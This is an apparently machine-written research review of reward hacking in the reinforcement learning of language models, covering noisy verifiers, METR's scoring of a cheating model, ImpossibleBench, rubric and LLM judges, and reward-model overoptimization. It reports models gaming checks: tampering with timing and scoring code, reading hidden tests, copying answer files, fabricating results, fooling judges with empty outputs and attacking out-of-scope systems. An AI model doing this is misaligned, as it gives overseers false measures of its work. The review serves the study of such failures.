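Reversing the results for a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in GRPO but not its size. With an error rate of 20%, four groups in five push the policy in the right direction and one in five pushes it the opposite way, so the average push is 60% of normal and still points towards better programs. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more damage. At a rate of only 10%, the best validation score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though this estimate rests on two runs.

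Models differ in how many wrong rewards they tolerate. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of questions.

In all of these experiments, the errors are random, so the policy can't learn to cause them. Thin tests differ because they accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang compares the results with the prediction in *Rate or Fate?* that wrong solutions disappear if the verifier is better than chance. Wrong solutions declined only in the DeepSeek model. A wrong program that always passes the thin tests gets the same reward as a correct one, so the reward does not directly discourage it.

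Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared both kinds of error on the same task. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. Both models started at about 20% accuracy. With a correct verifier, Qwen reached 85.6% on new problems. It reached 84.0% when the verifier accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, and 82.2% when the verifier accepted 50%.

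The researchers then made the verifier accept every response that contained a specific word. With "Certainly", Qwen reached only 64.3%, and with "python" it fell to 0.6%. OLMo3 showed the same pattern, reaching 93.5% with a correct verifier, 54.3% with "Certainly" and 2.0% with "python". A larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model behaved similarly.

A wrong answer gained a full point from either word, but the outcomes differed because the words came with different behaviour. Responses that began with "Certainly" usually did the arithmetic properly. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every response passed, and the model stopped improving. Responses that contained "python" gave Python-like code and then an invented output, so training on them replaced the arithmetic with guesses.

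The team chose three-word phrases that the untrained model already used and trained one model for each. They measured how often each phrase occurred and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Responses containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were slightly less accurate, by almost the same amount. The first phrase appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's responses, and rewarding it drove true accuracy down to 2%. The second appeared in 5.9%, and the model trained with it reached 89% accuracy without adopting it. Both phrases guaranteed a reward, so the size of the gain can't explain the difference. How often the untrained model used each phrase seems to have mattered more.

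The overall rate of accepted errors predicted little about how well training worked. In one comparison, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct value. Halving this range to cover only one side of the correct value reduced the accepted errors at the start of training but made the final results worse. The researchers suggest that the one-sided reward taught the models to guess too high or too low.

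Some predictable errors also did little harm because the policy didn't trigger them reliably. When the verifier accepted any response whose length fell within a certain interval, the models seldom learned to hit that interval reliably, and in most settings the error only slowed training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so a verifier that rewarded the word had no effect on it. *Checking the Checkers* calls an accepted error exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it. It classifies the errors from Zhang's thin tests as unexploitable, which is reasonable for those small models but may not hold for stronger ones.

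Egashira and colleagues also varied how often the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", which changed how much the word raised the expected reward. If the model starts with an honest pass rate of about 20%, a word that always works adds about 0.8. If the word works on only 80% of wrong answers, the gain starts at about 0.6 and disappears once the model solves 80% of the problems honestly. Correct answers also keep an advantage over wrong ones that contain the word. In this setting, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model began to collapse, then recovered after about step 100.

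At 50%, using the word still gave an expected gain of about 0.3 at the start of training. But the models were learning the arithmetic quickly, and honest work would soon pass more than half the time. Neither model adopted the exploit, and training went almost as well as with a correct verifier.

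## Records of frontier models: what cheating is worth in measured scores

In June 2026, METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

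An evaluation like this gives a finished model no reward and doesn't change its parameters. It can show how much cheating adds to a score, and other evaluations show when models cheat, but none of them shows what rewards a model received in training. They relate to training only indirectly, in that a pass/fail verifier with no monitor would reward the cheating runs as successes, which is how they are counted in the highest of METR's three estimates.

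### Three ways to score the same runs

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task, has the model attempt all the tasks, and fits a logistic curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so the hours describe the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it.

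| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks without data, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270 hours is an extrapolation, because the longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The two lower figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating, because both count a run with undetected cheating as a success. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

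The difference looks less extreme in pass rates than in hours. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which together determine the slope of its curve. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve had the same slope, the model would pass about 57% of eight-hour tasks with a horizon of 11.3 hours, 86% with 71 hours, and 95% with 270 hours. A 24-fold difference in hours would then correspond to about 38 percentage points on those tasks. This conversion is rough because the slope probably changes with the scoring.

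Each way of scoring also makes a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of them, so each successful exploit gained a full point. Counting them as successes measures the model's real ability only if it would have passed all of them honestly, in which case cheating gained nothing. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done about as well in those runs as in its other runs on similar tasks.

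METR thinks the highest figure overstates GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggest that the model is not far ahead of the best existing models. So some of the cheating probably turned failures into passes, but the data don't show how much.

METR's definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. By METR's count, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software, although METR cautions that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate.

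### Smaller effects in earlier models

Cheating made much less difference to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted reward hacks as successes. On tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes, that would raise the pass rate from 50% to about 57%, assuming the slope stayed the same. Removing seven tasks that METR considered broken or ambiguous raised the horizon nearly as much, to 3 hours 28 minutes.

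Cheating therefore increased the estimate about 1.4-fold for the earlier model and at least 24-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this difference comes from the measure. When a model already passes most of the long tasks, there are few failures left to determine where the curve crosses 50%, so a few extra passes can change the estimate a lot.

In 2025, METR found attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of all runs when it tested early versions of OpenAI's o3, according to OpenAI's system card. Even if every attempt had turned a failure into a pass, the average pass rate would have risen by only about one percentage point.

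The rate varied widely between tasks. One task in RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, asks the model to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with this task's scoring function. For example, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded a minimal running time, and got an implausibly high score. Because the score has no upper limit, an exploit can earn more than any honest solution.

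BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a participant's attempt to reproduce the results in METR's June 2025 blog post on reward hacking. According to the participant, METR found an unusually high rate of reward hacking on RE-Bench, where o3 in particular often "solved" tasks by exploiting details of the evaluation. The model could read the scoring code on these tasks, which made it easier to see what to change. A model that can't see the scorer has to guess how it works, so its exploits are more likely to fail.

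### Tasks that no honest attempt can pass

On METR's tasks, nobody knows how often the model would have passed honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this uncertainty by altering tests so that a model could pass them only by cheating. They made two versions of each of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as 3 from a function that should return 2. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one, so the same call must return two different results. The instructions told the model to follow the written specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they were wrong. The model could submit up to ten times and saw which tests had failed.

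The honest pass rate on these tasks is zero, so a working exploit always gains a full point. Even though the gain was the same, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. The two settings differed in tools as well as tasks, since the model had a full set of tools in SWE-bench and none in LiveCodeBench.

Other comparisons keep the tasks the same. The table shows how GPT-5's cheating rate changed with the instructions.

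| Change in the set-up | Conflicting tasks from | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% |
| Stricter prompt | SWE-bench | 66% to 54% |
| Option to hand the task to a human | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% |

None of these changes affected how much an exploit would add to the score. The option to hand over the task gave the model an acceptable way to finish without passing the tests. It also reduced o3's cheating rate from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A large gain is therefore not enough to make a model cheat, and models respond differently to alternatives to cheating.

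Zhong and colleagues also varied models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests completely cut successful cheating to nearly zero, which fits the explanation for o3's behaviour on RE-Bench, but it also reduced performance on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests readable but not editable restored that performance and stopped models from passing by changing the tests. Models could still write code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer.

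Some exploits were more elaborate and did not require editing the tests. When a value had to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer on the second call.

A model can also avoid the work by copying an answer it finds. The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, from September 2026, leaves an answer file where the model can find it. Reported cheating rates range from 48.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. Answers can also be left accessible by accident. CAISI, an AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, discovered that agents had found the solution to a cybersecurity task in a configuration file. Copying works as well on hard tasks as on easy ones, so its gain is close to 1 minus the honest pass rate.

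Cybersecurity evaluations give models many opportunities to cheat because the tasks involve breaking into systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. None of its prompts told models to cheat, and its automated monitor probably missed some cases. The Decoder reports that every frontier model in these tests tried to cheat. Common methods included looking up solutions online, probing the evaluation software for answers and attacking systems other than the intended target. OpenAI says a swarm of its own agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

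### Shortcuts on tasks with an honest solution

A model might also cheat when honest work would have succeeded. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that could all be solved honestly, such as processing data, searching logs and making programs faster. The models succeeded on 76% to 89% of the tasks. Thaman measured correctness and cheating separately, so a run could be both correct and an exploit.

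In one task, the model has to search a 50-megabyte log and list the entries that match certain conditions. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two calls. The answer was correct, so the run counted as a success. When Thaman removed the file, o3 solved the task honestly, so the shortcut saved about six tool calls but probably didn't improve the score.

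In their written reasoning, the models often describe such shortcuts as a way to save effort. One wrote that checking the hidden directory would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". Among the models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but if models do cheat to save effort, they may do so even when cheating doesn't raise their score. A pass/fail reward gives no credit for saved effort, but an honest attempt that runs out of time earns nothing, and Thaman's tasks had a 15-minute limit.

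Other shortcuts let the model skip the work entirely. In a task to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions. The program only looked for three numbers in a report and for a model file, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible numbers and saved an empty file. A verifier that relied on this program would have given full reward. Thaman's grader exposed the fabrication because it ran outside the agent's reach and recomputed the results on hidden data.

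Thaman also tried to block the exploits by restricting file access, protecting the scoring code and checking each step. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. If blocking exploits caused the entire 0.4-point drop in success, only about one in 14 of the blocked exploits had turned a failure into a success. The average gain was small partly because models could often do the work honestly and because the grader already rejected fabricated results. Blocking exploits under a weaker grader could have lowered scores much more.

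The SWE-Bench Pro V2 repair showed a similar mixture. After the team blocked GitHub, a model still solved about two-thirds of the tasks on which it had copied solutions. Models evidently use exploits even on tasks they could solve without them.

### Whether harder tasks lead to more cheating

If the size of the gain determines when models cheat, they should cheat more as tasks get harder, provided the exploit still works. Thaman tested this by making the same tasks harder, with two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks, while keeping the available exploits the same. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions.

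| Model | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman concludes that models turn to exploits when honest solutions become too complex compared with the shortcuts. The higher exploit rates on hard tasks fit a large gain from cheating there, but longer runs could also explain them. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so models had more opportunities to cheat on the hard tasks. If every call had the same small chance of an exploit, the longer runs alone would raise o3's rate from 11.8% to about 21%, slightly more than the 19.6% that Thaman measured. The same calculation predicts only about 1.1% for DeepSeek-V3, whose measured rate was 3.9%.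 Run length could therefore explain the whole increase in some models but not in others.

The benchmark also links tasks into chains, where each step needs the previous step's output. Cheating rose sharply when a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data or conditions hidden from the model, so the model can't confirm that its honest work will pass. This suggests that how often a model cheats may depend on its uncertainty about passing as well as its actual chance of passing.

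ImpossibleBench found, by contrast, that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a SWE-bench task if the original task was easy. The honest pass rate is zero on every impossible task, whatever the difficulty of the original, so the potential gain from a working exploit is the same on all of them. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the idea that a large gain encourages cheating.

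The two studies differ in how easily the model can make an exploit work. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models need longer to understand the code in the harder tasks, even just to cheat. Their measure also counts only cheating that passes all the tests, so failed attempts to cheat on hard tasks don't raise the rate. The two results are compatible in terms of expected gain, because Thaman made honest work harder while leaving the exploits unchanged, whereas the harder tasks in ImpossibleBench mainly reduced the exploits' pass rate.

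Failed attempts also seem to make cheating somewhat more likely. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, although some of the increase could come from having more chances to get an exploit right. This matches Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which typically cheated after several failed attempts. The label-listing that Helff and colleagues found in GPT-5 nano also became more common as tasks got harder. That comparison is cleaner than the others because listing the labels works in much the same way on every task.

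### Models with and without heavy reinforcement learning

Some of the differences between models may come from training. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pre-training. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good responses, while R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero cheated more in all four groups of tasks.

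The gap is large, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the models' later training also differed in other ways. It also doesn't show whether R1-Zero earned any reward from exploits during training. Reinforcement learning could have taught R1-Zero particular tricks or made it more persistent in looking for any way to finish a task. Training on examples could also have taught V3, but not R1-Zero, to avoid shortcuts.

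The intervals for the overall rates are a safer guide than the results for each group. Thaman describes ten instances of each group of tasks, with six steps in each, which gives 60 observations per group. The smallest possible nonzero rate would then be 1.7%, but the reported rates for V3 in the four groups are between 0.4% and 0.8%.

Comparisons within other companies point the same way. GPT-4o cheated in 0.9% of runs, compared with 6.8% to 11.8% for OpenAI's four reasoning models in the benchmark, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, even though both were among the most successful models. AISI likewise concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating and that capability alone does not explain it. Two models could therefore exploit the same loophole,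 for the same gain in score, at very different rates because of what their earlier training had reinforced or discouraged.

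## Experiments with graded and learned rewards

Exploits should be most likely to give small gains under graded rewards, where an exploit can raise the reward for a single episode by just a little. Developers use graded rewards mostly for partly working programs and for open-ended answers, such as medical advice, that no test suite can check. A trained model usually grades the open-ended answers, and it has weaknesses of its own.

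### Partial credit

Suppose the reward is the share of 20 tests that a program passes. A program that passes 14 without cheating earns 0.70. Hard-coding the expected output of one failing test raises the reward to 0.75, and doing the same for each of the other five adds another 0.05. Under a pass/fail reward, hard-coding the first five would add nothing, and the sixth would add a full point. With partial credit, a policy can therefore learn to hard-code outputs one test at a time.

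Partial credit also reduces the gain from an exploit that fakes every test at once. Overwriting the test function earns a reward of 1 under either scheme, but an honest program that passes 14 of 20 tests earns 0.70 with partial credit rather than 0, so the gain falls from 1 to 0.30. If the honest program passes only one test, the gain is still 0.95. Averaged over many tasks, the gain under partial credit is 1 minus the average share of tests passed. For a model that fully solves 20% of problems but passes 60% of tests on average, partial credit halves the gain from 0.8 to 0.4.

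### Reward models and gradual over-optimization

A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which a person or another model chose the better one. If the choices slightly favour long, confident or flattering answers, the scores usually will too. A policy can then raise its score slightly with each paragraph it adds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and verbosity as typical exploits when a language model is the judge, and contrasts them with the explicit rule-breaking seen under automatic verifiers.

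The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked both scores. Both scores rose at first, but with more optimization the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and fell.

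For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, a measure of how far training has moved the policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, and the score starts at zero. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to zero at *d* = *e*^(α/β). The second distance is about 2.7 times the first whatever the constants are. In terms of the KL divergence itself, a policy that moves about 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point loses its whole improvement, if the formula still holds there.

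This is the clearest example of exploits giving small gains. Between checkpoints, the policy's proxy score rises slightly more than the quality of its responses justifies, and these small excesses add up even if the reward model never scores a single response completely wrong. Larger policies gained less from optimization but ended with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that distance.

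The same pattern appears when developers train on the preference data directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers (the win rate), with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse, so the policies evidently exploited other features too.

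How soon the proxy and gold scores diverge depends on the proxy's accuracy, which depends on how many comparisons it was trained on. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) extended the scaling laws to cover the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies built on models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and their law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

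### Rubrics with many small criteria

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A language model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The medical rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* classifies have about 26 criteria per question, so an average criterion is worth about 0.04, close to the value of one test in a suite of 20.

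The study separates two ways the score can mislead. In the first, the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. To measure this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in one pair of runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in the other. A panel of three frontier models, which took no part in training, graded the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three panel models rejected.

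| Training judge | Medicine: new credits rejected by the panel | Science: new credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise under the weak judge is more informative than the level, because an error-prone judge will credit some unmet criteria at random. A few of these will be new at every checkpoint even if the policy has learned nothing about the judge. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

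With the weak medical judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 350 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, also rose and then fell, from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then to 0.277. The policy trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316 on HealthBench.

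The judge's errors were small and varied. In about a third of the 53,447 undeserved credits, the criterion had several parts and the answer was missing one of them. In about a fifth, the answer was only on the right topic. The mix hardly changed during training, so the policy seems to have gained credit from more of the same small errors without finding one that worked everywhere. The researchers ran each main setting only once. The panel is also made of language models, though its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

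In *STAR-GRPO*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the overall gap between a rubric score and an independent judge's score in medical reasoning. Before they applied their method, the rubric score was on average 0.29 higher than the independent score of 0.27, making it roughly twice as high. Their method gives less influence to responses on which a rubric judge and a rubric-free judge disagree, and it cut the gap to 0.23. Part of any such gap may come from one judge being more lenient than the other, even on honest answers, so 0.29 can't be read as the gain from exploits alone.

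The second problem remains even if the judge makes no mistakes. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing everything it should avoid. In the medical rubrics, criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. When the frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, models of the same kind preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and nearly three times as long.

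A single habit of this kind can add little to the score. Criteria for safety disclaimers make up 8.4% of the weight, and the share that answers met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, which added about 0.03 to the average score, out of a total rise of 0.135. A policy can get much of that 0.03 by ending its answers with standard advice to see a doctor. Some of the total rise came from better answers, so padding added less than 0.135. Yet many such habits together were enough to make the rubric-free judges prefer the untrained model.

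*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step to make such habits harder to learn. With equal weights, meeting a given criterion still adds the same amount to the reward on average, because each remaining criterion counts for more. But the gain is less consistent, and a fixed template that covers every listed point earns its reward less predictably.

### Learned verifiers that accept an empty answer

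A learned reward can also be pass/fail, as when a trained model judges an answer with a yes or no. Developers use such judges for mathematics and other questions with a known answer, because a program that compares text may reject a correct answer written in an unfamiliar form. Fooling the judge gains a full point.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how a collapsed training run showed them how easily a policy can fool an LLM judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently accepted these responses even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

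The researchers then tried ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. Every acceptance was an error.

| Judge | Average acceptance rate | Highest rate for one response on one set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

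The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would accept empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human markers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But that agreement was measured on real attempts at the problems, which a policy under training can stop producing. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote did not reliably help. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B's average acceptance rate on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on data that included 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong worked much better. The fine-tuned model accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses.

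The expected gain still depends on the honest pass rate. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the best empty response passed 90.9% of the time both on GSM8K and on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that an untrained Qwen2.5-7B base model solves 88.2% of GSM8K and 0.3% of the 2024 AIME. The empty response would therefore raise that model's pass rate by about three percentage points on GSM8K and about 90 on the AIME. The figures come from different papers and slightly different sets of AIME problems, but the difference between the two gains is far too large for that to matter.

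Huang and colleagues saw a learned verifier fail during training. A rule-based program checked each answer first, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the ones the program rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second checker, the trained policy averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to be a better verifier. Among the answers the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

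Training with this improved verifier went well for about 450 steps. Then the reward rose sharply while the true reward, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long runs of gibberish, and its accuracy collapsed. On a set of science questions, the verifier's reward exceeded GPT-4o's by about 0.2, which approximates the average gain from wrong answers the verifier accepted. The run's best score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was 35.9%, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%. Training with the rules alone reached 41.4%.

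Tests with prepared exploits show why the jump is hard to predict. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of answers consisting of empty symbols. The off-the-shelf version accepted 23.6%, yet policies trained with it didn't learn an exploit. The researchers suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find one. The averages may also hide a symbol that works reliably, because the researchers drew one at random for each problem, whereas a policy can learn to use the one accepted most often.

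xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, was much harder to exploit. It accepted only 0.2% of the empty symbols, and the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. This is one run, but it shows that a learned verifier can be robust.

The two studies seem to disagree about Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 0.4% of empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' tests. Different judge prompts probably explain much of the difference. Huang and colleagues' usual prompt for off-the-shelf judges omits the question and tells the judge to reject nonsense. Zhao and colleagues found that omitting the question cut this judge's acceptance rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. The same exploit can therefore gain nearly a full point or nothing, depending on the judge's prompt.

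### Graded rewards with a large jump

A score with intermediate values can fail in the same way. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a judge that marked reasoning 0 if fatally flawed, 0.5 if largely correct and 1 if fully correct. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% in the first 300 steps. Then the answers grew longer, because the judge gave verbose answers higher marks, and accuracy stopped improving. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum of 1.0. By then the policy was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question.

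If correct answers had earned 1 and wrong ones 0, honest work at its best would have earned about 0.44, and the filler would have earned about 0.56 more. Half marks for flawed attempts would change that gap, and the accuracy comes from different problems than the reward, but the gain is still far from small. The half marks probably helped the policy find the filler that earned full marks. A long wrong answer that earned 0.5 could score higher than the other attempts in its group, so training reinforced length before the policy had found anything that earned full marks.

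Multiplying the judge's score by a pass/fail check of the final answer prevented the collapse, because wrong answers then got no reward, however much filler they contained. A judge's preference for long answers can still affect how much reward correct answers get.

Adding rewards together is riskier than multiplying them. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave one point for a correct answer and another for an answer under 200 tokens. In one example, the task was to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A model trained only for correctness worked it out in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum gave a wrong guess in eight tokens. Both checks worked as intended, but a short guess always earns one point, while a long solution earns one only if it is right.

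In the paper's model of this choice, the short guess has an expected advantage of (1 − η)(1 − ρ) points. η is the chance that a single response earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that a serious attempt otherwise earns the reward for correctness. If no response can be both short and correct, η is zero and the advantage is 1 − ρ. This equals the gain from a perfectly reliable exploit under a pass/fail reward when the honest pass rate is ρ.

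Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems at least once in four attempts when the researchers simply added a point for brevity to the point for correctness. It solved 58.1% when a short answer earned the extra point only if it was also correct.

### Scores without an upper limit

When a reward is capped at 1, an exploit can gain at most the part of the score that honest work leaves unearned. Without a cap, an exploit can score higher than any honest attempt, as when o3 tampered with METR's timer. The best-known case is in OpenAI's 2016 post *Faulty reward functions*, which the AI Incident Database reprints. It describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game where the aim is to finish quickly but points come from hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught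 fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored more than is possible by completing the course normally.

Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, or giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to its goal. Such rewards leave the best strategy unchanged if they are "potential-based". Roughly, each position on the course has a value, and the agent earns the change in value as it moves. A boat that circles back to where it started would then gain nothing overall, whereas the targets in the lagoon gave it new points on every lap.

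The agent scored 20% more on average than human players, a modest gain for a score with no upper limit. The comparison isn't exact, because nobody reports what the same agent would have scored by racing properly. But a gain of that size was enough for the agent to abandon the race entirely. Each lap brought more points, which gave training a frequent and reliable signal.

Scores based on speed can produce much larger jumps. If the score is the speedup factor, a real improvement might earn 2, while a program falsely timed at a thousandth of its original runtime earns 1,000.

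### What keeps a gain small

The disclaimers in the medical rubric added only about 0.03 to the score, mainly because a disclaimer affected only the few criteria that required one. The gain was also small because the score had many possible values, which allows small gains, and could not exceed 1. Neither property rules out large gains. A program can still make a large gain on a score with many possible values by overwriting all 20 tests at once, and an exploit can gain almost a full point under a cap of 1 when honest work scores close to zero.

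Developers control the reward's scale and cap, but how much an exploit raises the score depends on which exploit the policy finds. In the rubric experiments, the judge marked all of a question's criteria in a single call. The policies learned to get undeserved credit for a few criteria at a time, but a response that fooled the judge as thoroughly as "Solution" fooled Qwen2.5-72B could have received credit for all 26.

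## Experiments on small reward terms under group normalization

In the medical rubrics, adding disclaimers raised the average score by only about 0.03. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, so if nothing else in the group varies, a difference of 0.03 can produce as large an update as a difference of 1. If updates were instead proportional to the gain in reward, the disclaimers should barely affect training.

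### How the size of a bonus cancels

Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, but one earns a bonus of 0.01, perhaps for neater formatting. The rewards are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.0025 and a standard deviation of 0.00433. The attempt with the bonus is 0.0075 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.0075 / 0.00433 = 1.73. Each of the others gets −0.0025 / 0.00433 = −0.58.

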